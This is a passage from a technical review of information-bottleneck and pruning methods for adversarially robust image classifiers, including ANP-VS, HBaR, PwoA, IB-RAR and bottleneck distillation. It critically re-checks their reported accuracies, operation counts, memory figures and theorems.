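| | Pretrained AT | 87.50 | 52.25 ± 0.7 | 66.10 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
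| | ANP-VS (VIB) | 87.56 | 53.41 ± 0.5 | 68.12 | 12.09 | 2.43 | 77.02 |
| | ANP-VS (BBD) | 88.18 | 56.21 ± 0.1 | 71.44 | 12.27 | 2.41 | 76.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | AT | 57.79 | 19.07 ± 0.8 | 32.47 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| | TRADES | 56.70 | 21.21 ± 0.3 | 32.81 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| | ANP-VS (VIB) | 59.77 | 21.53 ± 0.6 | 36.82 | 16.46 | 2.06 | 67.19 |
| | ANP-VS (BBD) | 59.15 | 22.35 ± 0.6 | 37.01 | 16.74 | 2.02 | 66.80 |

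The bottleneck version beat plain AT under white-box attack on all three datasets, by 2.1, 3.6 and 2.5 percentage points. Its clean accuracy matched AT's on CIFAR-10, was two points higher on CIFAR-100, and was slightly lower on MNIST, where its error was 1.14% against AT's 0.86%. An adversarially trained network can therefore lose most of its units without becoming more vulnerable to this attack.

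Its lead over the best dense competitor is much smaller, at 0.44 points on MNIST, 1.16 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 on CIFAR-100. Based on the standard deviations, the standard errors of these differences are about 0.44, 0.38 and 0.30 points, so only the CIFAR-10 lead is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

BBD was more robust than VIB on every dataset. Its 2.8-point lead on CIFAR-10 is far outside the spread, but its leads on the other two datasets are less certain, at about twice their standard error. The ±0.1 spread for BBD on CIFAR-10 is oddly small. It amounts to ten test images, while the other adversarially trained networks in the table varied by 0.5 to 0.9 points. Even with a more typical spread, BBD's lead there would be convincing.

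These results are old and come from a modest network, VGG-16. The 98 robust CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel collected in 2026 average 53.44% accuracy under AutoAttack, a harder test than PGD, though many of those models are far larger than VGG-16.

Madaan and colleagues tried five penalty strengths for each type of mask and reported one network for each dataset. They don't mention using separate validation images to choose it. If they used the test images, the reported results would slightly favour ANP-VS, possibly by as much as its smaller leads over other methods.

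The bottleneck results are also hard to reproduce. The paper lists the penalty strengths tried for VIB, 10 to 100 on MNIST and 0.0001 to 60 on CIFAR, but not the values chosen. Most of these values are too large for the printed formula. With β = 20, a single gate with a signal-to-noise ratio of 100 would add 92 to the loss, whereas guessing at random among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. The code presumably rescales the penalty, for example by dividing it by the 50,000 training images, which would turn 20 into 0.0004. The project page's example commands for ANP-VS all use BBD, so they do not show whether the VIB penalty is rescaled.

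### Which part of the method helps

ANP-VS adds learned masks (ANP) and a vulnerability suppression loss (VS) to adversarial training. Madaan and colleagues tested each addition separately, using BBD masks.

| Network | MNIST clean | MNIST PGD | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 99.14 | 88.03 | 87.50 | 49.85 | 57.79 | 19.07 |
| AT with VS, no masks | 99.24 | 90.36 | 87.44 | 51.52 | 57.74 | 20.06 |
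| ANP, masks without VS | 98.64 | 90.12 | 88.36 | 55.63 | 58.47 | 22.20 |
| ANP-VS, both | 99.05 | 91.31 | 88.18 | 56.21 | 59.15 | 22.35 |

On CIFAR, almost all of the gain came from the masks. They raised robust accuracy by 5.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 on CIFAR-100. Adding the VS loss raised it by only another 0.6 and 0.2 points, which is within the spread. On MNIST, each component alone added a little over two points, and the two together added 3.3.

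There is no such breakdown for VIB masks, so the contribution of the bottleneck penalty is unknown. The dense network with the VS loss gives a rough comparison. On MNIST it scored 90.36% and ANP-VS (VIB) scored 90.11%, so the VS loss alone could explain the whole gain there. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ANP-VS (VIB) scored 1.9 and 1.5 points higher than the dense network.

Some of that remaining lead may come from pretraining. ANP-VS starts from a trained network, and on CIFAR-10 Pretrained AT scored 2.4 points more than AT. The VS loss added 1.7 points to AT. If the two effects were additive, they would give 4.1 points, more than the 3.6 that separate ANP-VS (VIB) from AT. Such effects often overlap, so this does not show that VIB masks contribute nothing. Measuring their contribution would require training a dense network with both pretraining and the VS loss, and then adding the masks.

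The penalty also did little without adversarial training. The appendix includes networks pruned with VIB on clean images only:

| Dataset | Undefended, PGD | Pruned with VIB, PGD | Undefended, clean | Pruned with VIB, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.00 | 5.66 | 99.29 | 99.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.79 | 12.28 | 92.76 | 92.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.81 | 2.73 | 67.44 | 69.09 |

Pruning with VIB preserved or improved clean accuracy, but apart from a small robustness gain on MNIST, it left the networks about as vulnerable to adversarial attacks as before. This result agrees with the later tests of other bottlenecks under strong attacks.

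The 76.35% black-box accuracy reported for the CIFAR-10 network pruned with VIB is almost certainly a copying error, since the same row also gives 76.35% as the network's sparsity. That accuracy would be far above the 41.65% of the undefended network and even above the 71.44% of ANP-VS (BBD). The corresponding network pruned with BBD scored 42.88% in the black-box test, and the true figure for VIB is probably similar.

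Madaan and colleagues also varied the strength of the BBD penalty to produce CIFAR networks of different sizes. ANP-VS was more accurate than AT, both on clean images and under attack, up to a sparsity of about 80%. Beyond that, both accuracies declined, which they attribute to lost capacity and the removal of robust features. They also tried several penalty strengths for VIB, but published no curve of its accuracy against sparsity.

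The sweep included a simpler method that pruned on clean images, froze the masks and then trained adversarially. It was slightly more robust than AT but less accurate on clean images, and ANP-VS did significantly better. This comparison is the most direct support for learning the masks on adversarial examples, since both methods used the same type of mask. However, only ANP-VS used the VS loss, and freezing the masks also prevented them from adapting as the weights changed.

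### Does lower vulnerability explain the gain?

Madaan and colleagues attribute the robustness of ANP-VS to lower vulnerability, their measure of how far an attack moves the hidden features. ANP-VS does have the lowest vulnerability on each dataset, but across other networks the measure is a poor guide to robustness. These are the CIFAR-10 figures:

| Network | Vulnerability | White-box PGD (%) |
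|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.077 | 13.79 |
| Pruned with VIB on clean images | 0.035 | 12.28 |
| AT | 0.050 | 49.85 |
| AT BNN | 0.267 | 51.87 |
| ANP-VS (VIB) | 0.025 | 53.41 |

The network pruned on clean images had lower vulnerability than AT, but AT classified four times as many attacked images correctly. AT BNN had five times the vulnerability of AT but was slightly more robust. Differences in vulnerability also did not match differences in robust accuracy on MNIST, where Pretrained AT had nine times the vulnerability of AT (0.412 against 0.045) and about the same robust accuracy.

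Removed features have zero vulnerability, so the low vulnerability score of ANP-VS partly results from its sparsity. Low vulnerability may still contribute to robustness, but these results do not support treating distortion of the hidden features as the main cause of adversarial errors.

### Recounting the savings on MNIST

The tables report three measures of size. Memory is the space needed for hidden feature maps, as a share of what the original network needs. The xFLOPs figure is the number of operations in the original network divided by the number in the pruned one. Sparsity is the share of units removed. Madaan and colleagues also list how many units each layer kept, so readers can check all three.

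LeNet-5-Caffe starts with 20 filters in its first layer and 50 in its second. The second layer's outputs form 800 values, which feed a layer of 500 neurons. The VIB masks reduced these widths from 20-50-800-500 to 10-23-200-53. This leaves 286 of 1,370 units, a 79.1% reduction, which is close to the reported 78.48%.

Each filter covers a 5-by-5 patch, so it needs 25 multiplications for every input map and every position in its output. The first layer produces 24-by-24 maps and the second produces 8-by-8 maps. The second layer of the original network therefore needs 64 × 25 × 20 × 50 = 1.6 million multiplications.

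| Layer | Multiplications before | Multiplications after |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution (20 → 10 filters) | 288,000 | 144,000 |
| Second convolution (50 → 23 filters) | 1,600,000 | 368,000 |
| Fully connected (800 → 200 inputs, 500 → 53 neurons) | 400,000 | 10,600 |
| Output (10 classes) | 5,000 | 530 |
| Total | 2,293,000 | 523,130 |

The pruned network thus needs about 4.4 times fewer operations, not the reported 10.06. The reduction is much smaller than the sparsity might suggest because 97% of the removed units were in the fully connected part, which accounts for less than a fifth of the original operations.

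The gap is wider for memory. The original feature maps hold 20 × 576 + 50 × 64 + 800 + 500 = 16,020 values, and the pruned ones hold 10 × 576 + 23 × 64 + 200 + 53 = 7,485, or 46.7% of the original, whereas the table gives 4.87%. Counting the maps after pooling, which keeps one value from every 2-by-2 block, would only lower the share to 40.5%.

### The same count for all six networks

Applying this method to VGG-16, with its 3-by-3 filters, gives the following results. Each cell shows the reported figure first and the recount second.

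| Network | Sparsity (%) | xFLOPs | Feature-map memory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VIB | 78.5 / 79.1 | 10.06 / 4.4 | 4.9 / 46.7 |
| MNIST, BBD | 84.2 / 83.9 | 10.57 / 6.7 | 6.8 / 34.8 |
| CIFAR-10, VIB | 77.0 / 84.2 | 2.43 / 4.0 | 12.1 / 61.6 |
| CIFAR-10, BBD | 76.5 / 85.9 | 2.41 / 4.0 | 12.3 / 61.9 |
| CIFAR-100, VIB | 67.2 / 77.6 | 2.06 / 2.9 | 16.5 / 69.3 |
| CIFAR-100, BBD | 66.8 / 70.0 | 2.02 / 2.2 | 16.7 / 82.1 |

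The reported figures overstate the saving in operations on MNIST but understate it on CIFAR. They greatly overstate the memory saving on all three datasets.

The MNIST table lists more memory for the BBD network than for the VIB network (6.81% against 4.87%), even though the BBD network is narrower in all four layers (7-21-147-46 against 10-23-200-53). A different counting rule cannot easily explain this, because the narrower network's feature maps must take up less space however one counts them. The listed widths might come from a single run while the other figures are averages over five, but this probably doesn't explain the gap either, because the reported memory varied by less than half a percentage point between runs.

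The recounting method does closely reproduce a result from an earlier paper that shares an author with ANP-VS. In that paper, Lee and colleagues pruned the same LeNet with VIBNet to widths of 7-25-297-38 and reported 5.80 times fewer operations, and the method gives 5.84. They also reported memory of 2.98% for a fully connected network with widths of 138-98-26, which closely matches the share of weights kept (3.00%). The ANP-VS memory figures do not match the share of weights kept. The VIB networks keep 4.0%, 3.7% and 6.8% of their weights on the three datasets, while the reported memory is 4.87%, 12.09% and 16.46%. The project page does not define a counting rule either, so the difference remains unexplained.

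For feature-map memory, the recount is more plausible than the published figures. Dai and colleagues define feature-map memory in almost the same words, and their VIBNet networks kept 50 to 60% of it on CIFAR-10 and 60 to 74% on CIFAR-100. The layer widths explain the high share. On CIFAR-10, the VIB masks kept 57 of 64 filters in the second layer but 9 of 512 in the tenth. The first two layers produce the largest maps and account for 58% of the pruned network's feature-map memory.

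Running the CIFAR-10 network on a small device would therefore take about 60% of the original working memory, not 12%. The other savings are larger than the paper suggests. The network needs about 79 million multiplications per image instead of 313 million, and about 0.55 million weights instead of 15 million. VIBNet's clean-trained networks needed 71 to 116 million multiplications, depending on the version of VGG-16, so adversarial training does not seem to have required a larger network.

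The same recount affects the comparison with ADMM, which removed 80%, 75% and 65% of single weights on the three datasets. These figures are similar to the sparsity of ANP-VS, but ANP-VS (VIB) removed whole units, which eliminated 96%, 96% and 93% of the weights. It was also 1.6, 6.0 and 1.9 points more robust than ADMM. However, ADMM may not have been at its best, since its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 78.15%, more than nine points below AT's. Its CIFAR-100 sparsity is also uncertain, because it is listed as 65% in the paper and 75% on the project page.

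The limit of about 80% in the sparsity sweep is measured on the paper's own scale. The CIFAR-10 network reported at 76.5% sparsity has actually lost 85.9% of its units, so the true limit is probably higher.

### Evidence against gradient obfuscation

Madaan and colleagues checked for gradient obfuscation by varying the attack budget and the number of PGD steps. Some of their CIFAR-10 results follow, in percentages. The first four columns show 40-step attacks with different budgets, and the last three show attacks with ε = 0.03.

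| Network | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.07 | 100 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 40.54 | 13.79 | 4.16 | 1.46 | 11.76 | 13.71 | 13.68 |
| AT | 65.86 | 49.85 | 34.54 | 22.69 | 49.74 | 49.76 | 49.75 |
| Pretrained AT | 70.55 | 52.25 | 37.11 | 24.03 | 52.19 | 52.16 | 52.13 |
| ANP-VS (BBD) | 72.33 | 56.21 | 40.89 | 26.90 | 56.17 | 56.15 | 56.16 |

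ANP-VS outperformed the other methods at every budget, and its accuracy fell by only 0.05 points when the attack increased from 40 to 1,000 steps. On CIFAR-100, accuracy similarly fell from 22.35% to 22.26%. Madaan and colleagues conclude that additional attack effort has a negligible effect on their method.

Results for the undefended network cast doubt on this conclusion. The network kept 13.79% accuracy at ε = 0.03, although a working attack of this size normally reduces such a network's accuracy to about zero. Its accuracy was slightly higher after 1,000 steps than after 100. A stable score over 1,000 steps therefore does not demonstrate robustness, because this attack gave a similarly stable score for a network with no defence.

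One possible cause is that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, which extra steps cannot fix. The step size may also be a problem, because each step of 0.007 is almost a quarter of the budget, too large for the attack to settle on a precise solution. AutoAttack's version of PGD shrinks its steps for this reason. The weakness may affect adversarially trained networks less, since they tend to be less confident, but their PGD scores are still only upper limits on their robustness. On MNIST, the attack reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 0%.

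Madaan and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual images. It was sharply curved for undefended networks, smoother after either pruning or adversarial training, and smoothest for ANP-VS. They take this as a sign that ANP-VS does not obfuscate gradients. However, the plots follow the sign of the gradient according to the text, but two random directions according to the caption, and random directions would reveal little about what an attacker can do.

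A flat surface is not necessarily a good sign either, as the CEB network's plateaus showed. The VS loss could produce similar plateaus because it rewards the network for keeping its features stable under the specific attack used in training.

Other evidence is more favourable. Larger attack budgets always lowered accuracy more, and white-box attacks lowered it more than transferred ones, as they should if the gradients are useful. ANP-VS also runs without random noise at test time, which rules out stochastic gradients. These checks can detect some failures, but not how much accuracy a stronger attack would remove. Madaan and colleagues did not use a gradient-free attack, a loss other than cross-entropy or an attack aimed at particular wrong classes. AutoAttack, which covers all three, was new when they published their paper in 2020.

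The bottleneck version was tested even less. Its robust accuracies of 90.11%, 53.41% and 21.53% come from one white-box attack at one budget per dataset. Madaan and colleagues left it out of the 1,000-step tests and the sweep over budgets, and showed no loss surfaces for it. Good results for BBD cannot replace these tests, because the two kinds of mask change features in different ways.

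## Experiments with other bottleneck penalties in robust training and pruning

The ANP-VS experiments did not isolate what the bottleneck penalty contributes to robustness. Other researchers kept the bottleneck idea but measured information differently or changed how they trained the network, and several of them tested the same network with and without the penalty. Of these methods, only PwoA prunes a large part of the network, and it removes individual weights rather than neurons.

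### A kernel measure in place of mutual information

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures dependence by comparing pairs of samples, which avoids estimating a probability distribution. It relies on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. HSIC is high when images that resemble each other also produce similar outputs in a layer. For an image X and a layer's output Z, with kernels k and l,

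$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z) = \mathbb{E}[k(X,X')\,l(Z,Z')] + \mathbb{E}[k(X,X')]\,\mathbb{E}[l(Z,Z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{XZ}\big[\mathbb{E}_{X'}[k(X,X')]\,\mathbb{E}_{Z'}[l(Z,Z')]\big]$$

where X′ and Z′ are independent copies of X and Z. For a batch of n images, the estimate is tr(K_X H K_Z H)/(n−1)². The matrices K_X and K_Z hold the scores for every pair of images, and H subtracts the averages.

With the simplest kernel, the product of two numbers, HSIC is the squared covariance. Suppose four one-pixel images have the values 1, 1, −1 and −1. A neuron that outputs the same four values has an HSIC of (4/3)², or 1.78, with the image. A neuron that outputs 1, −1, 1 and −1 has an HSIC of 0. Gaussian kernels, whose score falls from 1 toward 0 as the distance between two values grows, also detect nonlinear dependence.

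Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*, added HSIC to the usual cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \lambda_x \sum_l \mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z_l) - \lambda_y \sum_l \mathrm{HSIC}(Y,Z_l)$$

The two sums run over all layers and replace the information terms I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y). The method, called HBaR, needs no noise, so the penalty applies to the same deterministic network that runs at test time. HBaR removes no neurons. To combine it with adversarial training, Wang and colleagues compute the classification loss on adversarial examples and the HSIC terms on clean images.

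### The sensitivity theorems

Wang and colleagues offer two theorems to explain why HBaR should help. Both assume a network with a single output h(X), continuous and bounded functions, and kernels that can approximate any such function. The first, with the constant from its proof (the printed theorem has a different one), is

$$\mathrm{Var}(h(X)) \le \frac{M_X M_Z}{M_F M_G}\,\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z)$$

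M_X and M_Z are upper limits on the network's output as a function of the image X and the layer Z, respectively. M_F and M_G are the same limits for the functions the kernels represent. The argument is that HSIC limits the covariance between any function of X and any function of Z. The network's output can be written as a function of either X or Z, so HSIC also limits its variance, which is its covariance with itself.

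The second theorem also assumes that the pixels are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For any change δ within the budget ε,

$$\mathbb{E}\,|h(X+\delta)-h(X)| \le \varepsilon\,\frac{c\,d\,M_Z}{\sigma M_F M_G}\,\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z) + o(\varepsilon)$$

Here d is the number of input values, o(ε) is a remainder that is negligible for small budgets, and c is a factor that grows slowly as ε shrinks. The proof uses the fact that, for normally distributed inputs, the covariance between a pixel and the output equals σ² times the average slope of the output with respect to that pixel (Stein's identity).

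Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real images need not be normally distributed. The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that limiting the average slope limits the average size of the slope. Upward and downward slopes cancel, so the average slope can be small even when the individual slopes are steep. For a single normally distributed pixel with σ = 1 and the output cos(20x), the average slope is zero but its average size is about 12.7.

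The same function is a counterexample to the first theorem. Its variance is about ½, but with wide Gaussian kernels its HSIC is almost zero, because the ripples average out among similar inputs. A low HSIC therefore rules out broad, smooth dependence on the image, but not the fine sensitivity that an attacker exploits.

### HBaR with and without adversarial training

Without adversarial training, HBaR's robustness depended on a very precise setting. The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with λy = 0.05, under 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255. HSIC is measured between the image and the last hidden layer.

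| λx | HSIC(X, Z) | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No HSIC terms | 3.45 | 95.32 | 8.57 |
| 0.004 | 30.12 | 95.45 | 5.23 |
| 0.005 | 11.56 | 95.44 | 23.73 |
| 0.006 | 6.07 | 95.35 | 34.85 |
| 0.007 | 4.81 | 95.13 | 15.80 |
| 0.008 | 4.44 | 95.13 | 8.43 |

Less dependence on the image did not mean more robustness. The undefended network had the lowest HSIC in the table and was among the easiest to fool. (These values are also too large for the formula above, which cannot exceed about 1 with Gaussian kernels, so the code presumably rescales HSIC.)

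The 34.85% did not hold up under a stronger attack. Kuang, Liu and colleagues trained networks with HBaR and CEB, without adversarial examples, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2023), and AutoAttack reduced both to 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, HBaR alone had reached only 8.33% under PGD.

HBaR's gains were smaller but more credible when it was combined with adversarial training. Wang and colleagues added it to plain AT, to TRADES, and to MART, a variant that gives more weight to images the network misclassifies. Each cell shows AutoAttack accuracy without and then with HBaR, averaged over five runs.

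| Dataset and network | AT | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 86.62 / 91.57 | 89.66 / 89.99 | 88.36 / 89.99 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 43.42 / 44.46 | 49.38 / 49.43 | 47.97 / 48.21 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 47.25 / 47.60 | 52.71 / 53.53 | 45.48 / 46.99 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 20.91 / 21.61 | 26.91 / 27.46 | 25.09 / 25.21 |

HBaR raised robust accuracy in all twelve comparisons, by an average of 0.6 percentage points on the two CIFAR datasets. Standard deviations between runs were mostly below 0.2 points, so most of the gains are probably real. Clean accuracy usually held steady or improved, and on CIFAR-100 with AT it rose from 59.91% to 63.84%.

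Both HSIC terms seem necessary on CIFAR-10. When Wang and colleagues added only the penalty on HSIC(X, Z) to TRADES on the WideResNet, AutoAttack accuracy fell from 52.71% to 45.33%. Adding only the reward for HSIC(Y, Z) lowered it to 51.50%. Accuracy improved only when they added both terms.

### PwoA: pruning a robust network without new attacks

Much of the same team also applied HBaR to pruning. In *Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks without Adversarial Examples*, Jian, Wang and colleagues (2022) present PwoA, which prunes an existing adversarially trained network using only clean images and so avoids running PGD at every step.

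Ordinary pruning on clean images destroys robustness, because the remaining weights adapt to clean accuracy alone. PwoA avoids this through knowledge distillation, with the original robust network as the "teacher". The distillation loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_D = \tau^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(h^{\tau}(X)\,\|\,T^{\tau}(X)\right)\right]$$

where h and T are the pruned network and the teacher. The temperature τ divides the class scores before they become probabilities. Scores of 6, 3 and 0 give probabilities of 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002 at τ = 1, but 0.367, 0.332 and 0.301 at τ = 30, the value in PwoA. The high temperature makes the pruned network match the teacher's scores for every class, including the unlikely ones, which carry information about how close an image is to each decision boundary.

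The full loss is λ·L_D plus the two HSIC sums from HBaR, with no ordinary classification loss. When Jian and colleagues added cross-entropy at full weight while pruning a CIFAR-100 network to a quarter of its weights, clean accuracy rose from 60.92% to 78.66%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 26.44% to 0.08%.

PwoA prunes with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which is also used in the 2019 pruning method that Madaan and colleagues compared with ANP-VS. Like that method, PwoA alternates between training the weights θ, with a pull toward a sparse copy, and resetting the copy to fit the size limit. A running record u of the differences between the weights and the copy strengthens the pull on weights that still differ, and each reset keeps only the largest entries of θ + u in each layer. If a layer may keep one weight and θ + u is (0.9, −0.5, 0.1), the sparse copy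 becomes (0.9, 0, 0), and training then pulls the second and third weights toward zero. After 50 passes through the data, PwoA fixes the mask and fine-tunes the remaining weights, for another 100 passes on CIFAR.

The size limit removes weights, whereas in VIBNet the penalty does the pruning. The HSIC terms only influence the values that weights take before and after pruning.

#### Robust accuracy by pruning rate

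Jian and colleagues pruned a LeNet on MNIST and a WideResNet-34-10 on each CIFAR dataset. The WideResNets were trained with LBGAT, a form of adversarial training guided by a normally trained classifier. Pruning removed the same fraction of weights from every layer. The figures are percent accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Dataset (unpruned accuracy) | Weights kept | Distillation only | Distillation and HSIC | Gain from HSIC |
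|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (91.57) | 1/4 | 89.28 | 90.00 | 0.72 |
| | 1/8 | 86.48 | 87.37 | 0.89 |
| | 1/16 | 76.00 | 77.21 | 1.21 |
| CIFAR-10 (52.61) | 1/4 | 48.26 | 49.03 | 0.77 |
| | 1/8 | 44.87 | 46.09 | 1.22 |
| | 1/16 | 42.01 | 43.33 | 1.32 |
| CIFAR-100 (28.93) | 1/4 | 25.52 | 26.44 | 0.92 |
| | 1/8 | 23.34 | 24.20 | 0.86 |
| | 1/16 | 20.11 | 21.43 | 1.32 |

Pruning with cross-entropy alone gave 0% in all nine cases, so nearly all of the preserved robustness came from distillation. The HSIC terms added about one point on average. When Jian and colleagues combined them with cross-entropy instead of distillation, the networks kept 13% to 47% on MNIST but scored 0% on both CIFAR datasets, so the HSIC terms could not replace the robust teacher on these harder images.

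Each figure comes from a single run, and the team chose the best weights for the loss terms. The full method had more settings to tune than distillation alone, which may have helped it slightly. But the HSIC terms improved the result in all nine tests, which is unlikely to be chance.

Testing only with PGD would have missed much of the damage from pruning on MNIST. With 1/16 of its weights left, the LeNet scored 94.43% under 20-step PGD, only two points below the unpruned network, but its AutoAttack accuracy fell by more than 14 points. ANP-VS's MNIST results come from PGD and transferred attacks, which might not reveal such a loss.

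#### Time saved and actual size

PwoA took 9.33 hours on one graphics card to prune the CIFAR-100 network to a quarter of its weights. The 2019 ADMM method and HYDRA, which both prune on adversarial examples, needed four to seven times as long as PwoA to match its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and they never matched it on CIFAR-100. These times exclude training the robust teacher, so PwoA saves time mainly for someone who can download one.

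PwoA can also use some adversarial examples. When they made up 20% of the training images, its AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a quarter of the weights kept rose to 51.07%, compared with 48.09% for HYDRA and 43.31% for the 2019 method. This comparison favours PwoA, because HYDRA trains with the TRADES loss and, as Jian and colleagues note, does worse on networks from LBGAT than on those from TRADES. With adversarial examples throughout, PwoA beat both rivals in every case except a CIFAR-10 WideResNet trained with TRADES.

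PwoA's pruning is unstructured, so on ordinary hardware the network needs about as much working memory and time as it did before pruning. Jian and colleagues leave structured pruning to future work.

At the smallest size, the pruned networks were more robust than narrower WideResNets with about as many weights, trained adversarially from scratch, by 10.47 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.35 on CIFAR-100. However, the narrow networks were trained with ordinary PGD, without a robust teacher, so the gap is not due to pruning alone. The narrow networks would also run faster on ordinary hardware.

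### IB-RAR: selected layers and channels

In *IB-RAR*, Xu, Perin and Picek (2023) apply the HSIC terms only to layers where they seem to help. To find these layers, they trained a separate network for each layer in the model, with the penalty on that layer alone, and kept the layers where the penalty improved accuracy under PGD. In VGG-16, these were mainly the last group of convolutional layers and the first two fully connected layers. Without adversarial training, penalizing only the selected layers gave 35.86% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with 25.61% when the penalty covered every layer.

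IB-RAR also masks the 5% of channels in the last convolutional layer that have the lowest HSIC with the label. In VGG-16, this is about 26 of the 512 filters in that layer, or 0.6% of the filters in the network. The mask is meant to remove noise, and the reduction in size is negligible.

The table shows 10-step PGD accuracy at ε = 8/255 without IB-RAR and then with it, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset and network | AT | TRADES | MART |
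|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 42.45 / 45.09 | 43.92 / 44.13 | 44.64 / 44.34 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 45.21 / 45.55 | 45.91 / 46.13 | 46.17 / 48.92 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 9.74 / 16.60 | 10.44 / 19.18 | 12.30 / 23.44 |

IB-RAR's large gains on CIFAR-100 were measured against poorly trained baselines. Wang and colleagues got 26.05% robust accuracy from plain AT with the same architecture, dataset and type of attack, more than the best IB-RAR network. AT's clean accuracy was also only 39.88% in the IB-RAR experiments, compared with 59.91% in their tests. IB-RAR may have compensated for an unsuitable training setup, such as too much weight decay, and may offer little to a well-trained network.

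On CIFAR-10, the gains with VGG-16 were larger under the C&W attack, at 3.5 to 4.0 points. But with ResNet-18, C&W lowered the AT network's accuracy only from 75.05% to 74.09%, so it was too weak to measure robustness there.

### Mutual information from a scoring network

Two methods from 2021 return to mutual information but estimate it with an extra network. This network, T, learns to give high scores to matching pairs of an image and its representation, and low scores to pairs that have been shuffled. The estimate is

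$$I(X;Z) = \max_T \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[T(x,z)] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\left[e^{T(x,z)}\right]$$

Estimating mutual information with a scoring network T does not require the representation to follow a normal distribution. But unless T is optimal, the estimate is a lower bound, and a low penalty may only mean that T is poor. VIB minimises an upper bound, so a low value guarantees that the representation carries little information about the input.

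#### Soft labels from a reference network

Qian, Chen and Huang (2021), in *Learning Robust Variational Information Bottleneck with Reference*, combined this estimate with soft labels. They first train a reference network on clean images, then train the VIB network to reproduce that network's final outputs on attacked versions of the same images. The method does not shrink the network. The results below are averages over five runs under 40-step PGD, with ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10.

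| Training | MNIST, no bottleneck | MNIST, VIB | CIFAR-10, no bottleneck | CIFAR-10, VIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.36 | 0.00 | 46.42 | 62.47 |
| PGD examples | 88.34 | 85.51 | 67.08 | 56.32 |
| PGD examples and reference labels | 0.36 | 93.64 | 71.65 | 75.78 |

Adding the bottleneck to ordinary adversarial training worsened results on both datasets, but with reference labels, the VIB network beat plain adversarial training by 5.3 points on MNIST and 8.7 points on CIFAR-10. The 0.36% figure for the MNIST network without a bottleneck is probably an error, since that network behaved almost exactly like one trained without PGD.

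The CIFAR-10 attack was too weak. It left an undefended VGG-16 with 46.42% accuracy and an adversarially trained one with 67.08%, whereas Madaan and colleagues measured 49.85% for an adversarially trained VGG-16 under the same budget and number of steps. The VIB network also had a different architecture from the VGG-16 it was compared with, so the four-point lead in the last row cannot be attributed to the bottleneck.

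#### The Adversarial Information Bottleneck

In *Adversarial Information Bottleneck*, Zhai and Zhang (2021) use "adversarial" to mean that two networks have opposing objectives. The scoring network is trained to maximise the estimate of mutual information and the classifier to minimise it, without any adversarial examples. To save time, they take only one step toward the maximum at a time and use only the most influential pixels. Both shortcuts tend to lower the estimate, so the penalty may miss some of the information that gets through.

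The experiments used a fully connected network on MNIST and convolutional networks on Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, without shrinking any of them. On MNIST, the method's accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.1 was 72.1%, compared with 7.9% for an undefended network, 16.4% for VIB and 36.1% for dropout. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.05, its accuracy was 41.8%, below dropout's 46.5%. DeepFool, an attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary, needed an ℓ2 change of 1.40 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.50 for the undefended network.

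Zhai and Zhang ran no PGD attack and included no adversarially trained network, so the gain over adversarial training is unknown. They used FGSM and an iterative gradient search, and attacks of these kinds had made earlier bottlenecks look more robust than they were.

### Distillation from a robust teacher

Kuang and colleagues argue that CEB's class centres are too crude a target, because images of one class differ. Their information bottleneck distillation (IBD) replaces the class centre with the features that a robust teacher computes for that particular image. With normal distributions of equal variance, the KL penalty reduces to a squared distance, and the loss becomes

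$$(1-\alpha)\,CE(h(x), y_t) + \alpha\,CE(h(\tilde{x}), y_t) + \beta \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}\,\|t_i(\tilde{x}) - s_j(\tilde{x})\|^2$$

Here x̃ is the attacked image, y_t is the teacher's soft label for the clean image, and t_i and s_j are features from layers of the teacher and the student, resized to match. Learned attention weights a_ij determine which teacher layers guide which student layers. Kuang and colleagues set α to 0.9 and β to 0.8.

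The penalty limits only the information about the image that the student keeps beyond what the teacher's features contain. If the teacher retains every detail, the student can do the same without penalty. In practice, the term is a form of feature distillation, and the teacher determines how much the student compresses.

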